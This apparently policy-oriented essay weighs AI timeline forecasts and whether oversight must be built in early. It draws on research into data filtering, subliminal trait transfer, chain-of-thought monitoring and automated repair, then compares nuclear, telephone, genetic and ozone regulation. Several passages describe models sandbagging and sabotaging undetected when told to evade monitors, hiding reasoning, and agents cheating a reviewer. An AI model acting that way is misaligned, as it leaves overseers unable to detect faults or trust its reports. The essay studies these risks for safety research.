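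Others have given shorter and longer forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, spoke about his in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports it alongside his own in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave his to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published its results in June.

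| Forecaster | Date (2026) | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz | November | AI systems taking control from people | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November | The same | Somewhat less than 50 per cent in 2027 |
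| Clark, in Axios | May | A model that can make a better version of itself, entirely alone, when someone asks | More than 60 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | June | AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The forecasts in the table differ partly because they predict different things. An AI system could take over AI research, where computers can check much of the work, and still be a poor lawyer or teacher. The experts' date of 2050 is therefore weak evidence of when AI companies could do without researchers. The experts answered before METR published its study, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

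The short forecasts also deserve caution. Lifland and colleagues say METR's study was the biggest reason they changed their forecast, and Mowshowitz was also responding to it, so several of the alarming forecasts from November rest partly on the same evidence. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it has made progress about 1.2 times as fast if the true acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.4 times as fast if it is 3. A forecast that starts from 1.7 is subject to all of this uncertainty.

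The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. At the end of 2025 it moved its model's date for superintelligence back to 2034, and Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they made the much larger change. They deserve credit for publishing these revisions, but a date that moves this far in a year is a weak basis for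 a law with a fixed deadline.

Extrapolating from the same data can give different answers. If Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads is counted as 1 per cent in February and keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 51 per cent in February 2027. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, with the odds multiplying by the same amount every six months, it would reach about 92 per cent. Two observations can't show which is right. Lifland and colleagues project automated researchers in late 2027 from Anthropic's automation data, but in mid-2028 from employees' reports of their own productivity.

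None of these dates marks the end of the time available to govern AI. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the arrival of a capable system, the point when people are no longer involved in the research, and the point when human decisions no longer change the outcome. He thinks it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that people will pass that last point in 2027. A company with fully automated researchers could still keep people in charge of them, though its work would go more slowly.

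### Whether writing less code means deciding less

So far, people have handed over much more of the work of AI development than of the decisions about its direction. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent in about 15 months, while people continued to set the goals. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. People's influence therefore has not always fallen as AI's share of the work has risen, at least so far.

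Anthropic's staff now have more choices to make about what to pursue, because Anthropic says its employees produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can take on. But they have less time for each choice and rely more on evidence that AI has prepared. Suppose a manager picks one of ten experiments Claude has proposed, after reading Claude's summary of results Claude produced. The manager has made a real decision, but may never learn of a different experiment that a person would have suggested.

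Anthropic's published figures show that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has been falling for a year, even on the hardest tasks. The company presents this as evidence that Claude is getting better, which is probably true, but the rate would also fall if people were checking less carefully. Anthropic could test for this by planting known errors in the work its staff review and counting how many they catch. If reviewers still catch nearly all of them, they are making fewer corrections because Claude makes fewer mistakes. If they catch fewer each quarter, people are losing influence over the design even though they still approve every change.

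## Whether built-in oversight lasts better than added oversight

The harm from a fault that reviewers miss during a model's development depends partly on how well the developer can correct the model later. The case for building oversight in assumes that late correction is expensive or unreliable. Software engineers have long believed something similar about ordinary programs, but their experience suggests that this shouldn't be assumed without evidence.

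### The cost of fixing software late

*Software Engineering Economics* (1981), by the American software engineer Barry Boehm, is the classic statement of the belief that errors cost more to fix the longer developers leave them. Boehm charted this increase using data from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. In large projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold before developers delivered the program. The usual explanation is that a sentence in the description of what a program should do is easy to change at first, but once programmers have built on it, they may have to rewrite hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and the manual.

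Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind this rule and found little. Nearly every source they traced led back to Boehm's book or his related work, and they often could not get the original data. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had kept detailed time logs. Developers did not take consistently or substantially longer to fix faults in later stages than soon after making them.

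Most of the 171 teams were small, and all used a management method that included frequent reviews and came from the institute that employed two of the study's four authors. The study covers only faults that developers fixed before delivery, so it is poor evidence about faults that customers discover. But it counts against a general law. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools have made changes much cheaper than they were in the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards.

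Good design can also make late changes cheaper. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile-defence system with a million lines of code in which the cost of fixes rose slowly. Boehm himself credited this to the team, which had dealt with risks in the system's architecture early. In effect, the team had built in the ability to correct the system later.

The lesson about tools and design carries over to AI models, but the cost figures probably don't. A programmer who finds a fault can usually read the faulty line, change it and run the tests again. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that developers set by training. To correct the model, they have to train it further and then test whether its behaviour has changed. This can be quick and cheap, but for AI, whether a late fix lasts matters more than what it costs. The model may pass the tests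 while still having the fault, which can then reappear when someone trains the model again or words a question differently.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. During post-training, developers adjust its behavior, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is still part of training, but it changes a model that has already done most of its learning.

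Anyone who has a copy of the model can undo much of this later work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that earlier attempts to make such safeguards permanent consistently failed within a few hundred steps of further training. They suspected this was because the dangerous knowledge was still in the model, so they tested whether never teaching it would be safer.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some on all the text and others on text from which they had removed documents that might help someone cause biological harm. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small language model then checked some of them and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the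 main stage of pretraining. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about that subject, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly disabled a leading post-training safeguard, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

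This is good evidence that a safeguard can last longer if developers build it in at the start, but weaker evidence that it lasts long enough. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who could afford that could probably afford several times as much. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power. The relatively harmless dataset used in these tests and its accompanying evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make.

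A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody shows it. When the researchers gave their filtered models the relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. A safeguard added in post-training worked better against this, because it disrupted the way the model processed such material. The two methods therefore worked best together, but even the combination failed against an attacker who both retrained the model and showed it the information.

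Filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on tendencies, which is its most important limit for oversight. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness or obedience from almost any text, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents. If they are right, developers can't use filtering to give a model the tendencies that oversight depends on, such as reporting honestly and stopping when told to.

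Collingridge's worry about safeguards that are hard to remove applies less to filtering than it might seem. If a filter removed too much, a company that keeps its model on its own computers could later let the model consult a database of the missing information when trusted scientists use it, without retraining the model. The company could do little about a filter that had let too much through, other than filter the data properly for its next model.

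### What a model passes to its successor

Filtering training data by subject works only if people can tell which documents would cause the problem. This is harder when AI systems write the data, because a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a second model on the rest. The second model becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although the word never appears in its new training data.

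Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' common origin. If both models started from the same parameters, training the second to imitate the first's output on any subject can move its parameters in the same direction as the first's. The second model can therefore acquire the first's fondness for cats by training on the numbers it produced. The researchers did not find the effect between models that started from different parameters.

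Results from later experiments differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that takes relatively little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone, but it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One model that learned to favour wolves mentioned them in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only about 13 per cent when given none.

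Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer even when they retrained a whole model, and between models with different starting parameters, training data or architectures. But the transfer was usually much weaker. When both models were copies of the same original, 97 per cent of the trained models favoured the chosen animal more strongly than any model in a comparison group, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting parameters and in the order of their training data, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point, though in one case by 61.

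A reviewer would find it hard to spot what carries the trait, because the lists contain only numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the first model's numbers with random ones that kept only its tendency to use some numbers more often than others. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect survived in one family of models, and no more than 36 per cent in another.

These experiments used small models and harmless preferences, so they don't show that a frontier model would pass on a tendency to deceive. A single transfer also can't show whether faults would compound or fade over many generations. The experiments do suggest that the risk is greatest when a company creates a successor by training an existing model further on data from a close relative, since this is closest to the conditions in which traits passed most strongly. Starting again with new parameters lowers the risk but may not remove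 it.

Testing the older model for bad traits would help, though it may not be enough. Tang and colleagues trained models to like bears, using documents that expressed the preference at the start or at the end. Both groups liked bears about equally, but the models trained on the preference at the end passed on much more of it. A developer would therefore want to know which traits the older model had and how it had acquired them.

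This is a reason to record which model produced each piece of training data and what that model was trained on. Keeping the record takes little work if developers do it as they create the data. Without a record, developers who discover a fault three generations later may not be able to work out which models share it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Developers can also accidentally lose a useful form of oversight. OpenAI's monitors scan a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of trouble, and investigators relied on this reasoning after the Hugging Face attack.

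*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, explains why this works. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token. If a model needs a longer series of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. Because the model learned to write from human text, people can usually understand what it writes.

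The notes may still be incomplete, because a model can do a short piece of reasoning without writing it down and may leave out the part that would reveal its misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning and tasks for which it merely tends to. Monitoring is more dependable for the first kind, and they think many of the most serious dangers, such as sabotage that takes careful planning, involve tasks of that kind.

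They also describe several ways developers could lose this visibility. Long training that rewards only correct answers may cause a model's notes to drift away from ordinary language. If developers penalise the model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them while still acting on them. Even rewarding shorter notes could remove steps that a reader needs. Here, building oversight in partly means not training the model to make its notes look better, because that can ruin them as evidence.

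A model's design also affects how easily people can oversee it. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes information through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. A model like this can do more with less computing power, but it also does more of its reasoning out of sight. If a 100-layer model runs 50 of its layers five times, it performs 300 layers' worth of unseen work between one token and the next, instead of 100.

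OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, replied that the company had limited its use of this method to keep the reasoning readable. Several experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

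Two days after these reports began, OpenAI published its own results. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

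It isn't clear how much of this came from the new design. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. A more capable model can solve harder problems without notes, so it needs them for fewer tasks. If this is the main cause, a company's models could become harder to monitor even if it kept the same architecture.

OpenAI stresses that these were mostly tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but a drop in readability makes such a result harder to interpret. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80 cases in the more readable model and 40 in the other, the less readable model receives half as many warnings without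 behaving any better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra improved, including tests of its actions. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also revised it to say that an absence of observed failures does not show a model is reliable in every setting.

Developers might be able to restore some readability afterwards. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. But somebody would have to check the translation, and they would have little to compare it with. If readability declines during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, going back to a version saved before the decline. This works only if the company has measured readability all along, kept the earlier version, and is willing to give up whatever the model learned in between.

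Korbak and colleagues would have developers weigh the readability of a model's reasoning with other evidence when they decide whether to train or release the model. They would not preserve readability in every case, because some kinds of training that act directly on a model's reasoning might make the model much safer, and an absolute rule against them could do harm. A company could still choose speed over readability, but it would at least have to measure how much readability it lost.

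### Repairing a model afterwards

The best evidence for late correction comes from a study in which AI systems did the repairs. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley set teams of Claude agents to work on small models that other developers had already trained. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of failure:

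- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with harmful requests in disguise
- obedience to instructions hidden in a document or web page
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- false confidence

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent studied earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model and described it in a short paper. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's methods, but they never saw the test questions.

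The score combined several tests of the same failure in a way that penalised uneven results. If a method removed 90 per cent of the problem on one test and 10 per cent on another, it would score 30 per cent rather than the ordinary average of 50. If it made no progress on one of the tests, it would score zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

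The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had not been targeting. The selected methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer simulated conversations, the repaired models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after a little over six hours on average. In a separate experiment, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

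This result overstates the agents' advantage over the human researchers, who had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried one method after another. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison. The more useful finding may be that repair has become cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a person cost $150 an hour.

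The researchers also tested a case closer to the one that worries people, in which a model helps to train a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had received only part of its safety training. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. The corrected version scored 65 per cent on the researchers' measure of good behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The result covers only the ten failures, so the two versions may differ in ways the test did not measure.

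The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, Claude also did the checking, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the checks might have missed a more determined agent.

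All of these repairs depended on tests that people had already built. An agent can improve a score for deception only if the test can detect deception. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to new or rare failures that nobody can yet measure, or to research that people find hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that in such cases an AI system's research may look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor other systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. The developer would then release an unsafe model with more confidence than before.

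It is also unclear how long the repairs last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether they survive a long period of further training on other tasks. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, although they tested safeguards against dangerous knowledge rather than corrections to behaviour. A company that controls its model can retest it after each round of training and repeat the repair if necessary, but nobody can do this for every copy of an open-weight model.

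### What has to come early

How early developers need to build in oversight depends on the case. They can correct many known faults late, sometimes with very little effort, as long as they still control the model and can measure the fault. They have to act earlier when waiting would lose information they can't recover, or when other people will be able to undo their work.

| Measure | When developers need to do it | What happens if they wait |
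|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous knowledge out of a model others can retrain | Before pretraining | Anyone with a copy can recover the knowledge more easily |
| Record which models produced the training data | While creating the data | Nobody may be able to trace an inherited fault |
| Keep reasoning readable | While designing and training the model | A translation may help, but is hard to check |
| Save earlier versions of the model | Throughout training | There is nothing to go back to |
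| Correct a known, measurable fault | After pretraining, and again if it returns | The fault does harm in the meantime |
| Filter answers, monitor actions or require approval | Before the model can do harm, then at any time | The model runs without that protection |

The last row depends on the others more than it appears to. A company can install a monitor in a day, as OpenAI could have done before its July tests, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is only as reliable as that reasoning. A person who approves each action has the same problem. Added oversight can therefore weaken because of a choice somebody made months earlier about speed or cost, even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

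Most of the early measures would still be useful if developers turned out to be wrong about the danger. Records and saved versions don't require anyone to predict which fault will appear, and they leave the company free to change its mind. Filtering requires more foresight because someone has to decide what a model should not know. Preserving readable reasoning could become the most expensive measure if designs that hide reasoning prove much cheaper to run. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

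The table has no row for tests because they are needed at every stage. Chen and colleagues' agents could work so quickly because other researchers had spent years learning how to measure deception, bias and other failures. No one has begun that work for failures that will first appear in next year's models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast such failures from what went wrong in earlier generations, so that researchers could prepare the tests before they need them.

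## What earlier technologies show about early and late control

Many people who want safeguards in AI before it is finished also believe more broadly that people control any technology early or not at all. The history of older technologies offers a way to test that belief.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner compares introducing a technology to passing a law that will shape public life for generations. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce the technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, until the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes".

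Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. In his account, the planner Robert Moses made about two hundred of them too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers off his roads and away from a popular beach. Scholars have since disputed the story, but it illustrates why people want to build rules into a design. A low bridge needs no enforcement and can outlast the official who ordered it by decades.

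Some of Winner's other examples suggest that a good deal of choice remains later. After growers began using a mechanical tomato harvester, engineers added electronic sorters, which changed its effects on wealth and power in Californian farming. In the 1970s disabled people campaigned against buses, buildings and pavements they could not use, and by 1980 designers were reworking many of them, though the changes were late and expensive. Winner's claim that choice is widest at the start is therefore easier to defend than his claim that it later disappears.

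### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States had 11 strategic nuclear weapons, according to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and no other country had any. There would never again be so few to control. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, endorsed a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear work. The authority's staff would do research as well as inspections, because inspectors who fell behind the science might not recognise a new threat.

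President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the United States would start destroying its own weapons only after the plan was in place. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and enforcement later. Neither government changed its position. The Soviet Union abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December, and the Baruch Plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. By 1949 the United States had 235 strategic weapons and the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb.

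Nuclear technology was still easy to control in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to give up its advantage first. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had shaped the original proposal, called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". A gentler version might have failed too, since a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted no outside control at all.

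The plan's designers also mistakenly thought uranium was rare, so that whoever owned the mines could control the bomb. By the 1950s it had turned out to be much more common, and owning every mine was no longer realistic. Even if the Soviet Union had agreed to the plan, the authority would have needed a new method of control within about ten years. Advocates of early action tend to leave out this side of the Collingridge dilemma, that early controls have to be designed before the technology is well understood.

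After the plan failed, the weapons gained powerful supporters. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, estimates that the United States built about 66,500 warheads of roughly 100 types. He blames this partly on rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear weapons. In the 1950s one general told Congress that the army alone needed 151,000.

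In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a weaker successor to the plan, called Atoms for Peace, which offered American nuclear knowledge to countries that promised not to build weapons. It led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear material but, unlike the authority Baruch proposed, does not own it. According to Summerscales, some countries that received help, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons anyway.

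The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The five nuclear powers it recognised promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads a year earlier. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries out. If so, the delay helped to produce the agreement, though the world went through the Cuban missile crisis in the meantime.

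The treaty has had mixed results. Almost every country has joined, but nine now have nuclear weapons, and together they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The last three treaty reviews ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a dispute over Iran for the latest failure. Nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the treaty.

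Governments have found it easier to reduce the number of nuclear weapons than the number of countries that have them. By September 2023 the American stockpile had fallen to 3,748 warheads, 88 per cent below its peak, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains it. A government can dismantle a warhead decades after building it, but it can't erase the knowledge of how to build one. In AI, too, a company can shut down a data centre more easily than anyone can withdraw a published method.

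### Locks on existing weapons

A less ambitious kind of nuclear control worked better, although it also came late. By 1962 the United States had 25,540 warheads, according to the U.S. government (2014), and had sent many to Europe. President Kennedy worried about who might be able to fire them. In June, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered coded locks for all U.S. nuclear weapons that were already with NATO commands or would be sent there. These locks, now called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

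Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had explained the options in a memo eight days earlier. He admitted that the available locks had shortcomings. Engineers could fit an electromechanical lock to most aircraft bombs and to the warheads of longer-range missiles. Some bombs could not easily take one, so a simple combination lock would temporarily cover the socket for the arming plug. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific lock for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon that soldiers fired from a jeep or a tripod.

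He expected the locks to stop a deranged individual and to deter troops from firing without permission in a crisis. They would not stop an organised group that seized a weapon and tried to bypass the lock. He therefore also wanted engineers to build an electronic lock into every future weapon, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist". The government could decide later who should hold the codes. In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

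The locks are a clear counterexample to the claim that control comes early or not at all. But because they were added late, the weapons hardest to adapt got the weakest protection, and some of these were small weapons that troops might take close to the front. Engineers could add the locks because American custodians still held the weapons, even those meant for allied forces. An AI company can add controls to a finished model in this way only while it holds every copy.

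### Telephone interception

By 1994, when the telephone was more than a century old, companies were moving to digital exchanges and mobile phones. Police had traditionally tapped calls by connecting equipment to a wire, and they feared they would lose this ability. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority can listen in. Other countries adopted similar rules, and manufacturers built interception functions into equipment they sold around the world.

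The police kept their access, but intruders later used the same kind. In Greece in the mid-2000s, somebody secretly switched on a mobile network's interception functions and listened to senior officials' calls. In 2024, officials and reporters revealed that hackers had broken into telephone companies in the United States and reached systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps.

An intruder who gains the right permissions for a built-in access point can do whatever the police can do, because the equipment checks permissions. Building the access in also made it harder to remove. An employee can disconnect a device from a single wire, but an interception function may be part of every exchange a company owns, and the law may forbid the company to remove it.

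This case matters for building oversight into AI because many proposals depend on special access. If a law required a channel for inspectors to examine a model's internal workings, a spy who got into that channel might be able to copy the model. A criminal who gained control of a legally required emergency stop could shut down the AI system that a hospital relies on. The intruder might also be an AI agent, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

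The nuclear locks carried less of this risk, although they too depended on who held the codes. A lock makes a stolen weapon less useful to the thief, whereas an interception function built into a telephone network helps an intruder. Safeguards that only block an action are therefore usually safer to build in than those that open a way into a system, but blocking can also do harm, as an emergency stop shows.

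### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975, about two years after the first such experiments, researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. They called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, offered safety guidelines for others and recommended that research continue, according to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016).

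The idea was to match the precautions to the suspected danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules along these lines in 1976. The agency relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s, as experiments continued without the feared accidents and biologists learned more about the risks.

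Early rules can therefore be reversible, even when they start out too strict. Officials could revise the guidelines without a new law from Congress, which helped. The rules also let most of the research go ahead, and that research produced the evidence for relaxing them. A complete ban would have produced much less. Collingridge recommended this approach, in which people can correct a mistake with little harm. The biologists' mistake mainly delayed certain experiments by some years.

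Asilomar is weaker evidence that early rules prevent disasters. If the dangers were small to begin with, nothing terrible would have happened without the rules either. The organisers also concentrated on laboratory accidents and largely left aside biological weapons.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* mentions a study that found similarities between genetic engineering and AI, including new kinds of risk that are hard to reason about. But in 1975 hardly any genetic engineering industry existed to object to a pause, while today's AI companies have investors who would lose a great deal from a long moratorium. AI researchers could still copy the flexible form of the biologists' rules, but getting everyone to follow such rules voluntarily would be much harder.

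### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as a safer way to cool refrigerators, because they do not burn and are not very poisonous. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments did not agree on worldwide limits until the Montreal Protocol of 1987, more than fifty years after CFCs came into use.

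By then CFCs were part of daily life in every rich country, but the treaty still worked. It first required governments to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments soon tightened this to an almost complete phase-out, which rich countries reached in 1996. Poorer countries got more time and financial help. The ozone layer has begun to recover, but full recovery will take until the middle of this century or later because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

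The treaty had two advantages that many environmental agreements lack. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could limit production at a few factories instead of checking millions of refrigerators. Those companies could also develop substitutes, which let people keep their refrigerators and let the companies keep selling chemicals. Once the largest producers expected to profit from the replacements, they had less reason to resist a ban on CFCs, especially one that also applied to their competitors. Some of the replacements later proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut those too.

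AI shares the advantage of having few producers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the advanced chips they depend on also come from a few companies. Hatz describes proposals to control chips much as governments control nuclear material. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of trained weights. Someone who downloads a finished model can use it without a factory and with far fewer chips than the company needed to train it.

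AI has no obvious equivalent of the substitutes. A company can't replace powerful models with a product that does the same work without the danger. Safeguards that cost very little come closest, such as the training-data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Companies have little reason to fight a rule that requires such safeguards, but much more reason to fight one that slows them down, because no substitute would replace the lost income.

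### What four cases can prove

The table puts the six main attempts at control in order of date.

| Attempt | How settled the technology was | What people did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very new, with 11 strategic weapons in one country | Proposed international ownership of uranium and dangerous nuclear work | Failed, and an arms race followed |
| Coded locks, from 1962 | Settled, with more than 25,000 American warheads | Added locks to existing weapons and planned to build them into new ones | Reduced the risk of unauthorised use, with weaker protection for some weapons |
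| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Settled, with five nuclear powers | Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them today |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Very new, about two years after the first experiments | Paused some experiments and set precautions for others | Research continued, and officials later relaxed the rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Settled, after more than fifty years of use | Phased out the chemicals in stages | Succeeded, though the damage is taking decades to heal |
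| CALEA, 1994 | An old service moving to new digital networks | Required access for police in the design of networks | Police kept their access, and intruders used the same kind of access |

"Early or not at all" is wrong as a general rule, and the table has at least two counterexamples. The coded locks and the Montreal Protocol came after the technologies they governed had spread, and both achieved much of what their supporters wanted. The Baruch Plan also shows that acting early doesn't guarantee control.

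It could still be true that late control usually works less well. Four technologies can't show whether it does, because we can't tell from them what share of all early and late attempts succeed. If we count the locks and the two treaties as late successes, Asilomar as an early success, and the Baruch Plan and CALEA as early failures, then all three late attempts succeeded and only one of the three early ones did. But even if timing made no difference, both failures would fall among the early attempts one time in five. The classifications are also disputable. CALEA was late for the telephone but early for digital networks, and a police officer might call it a success.

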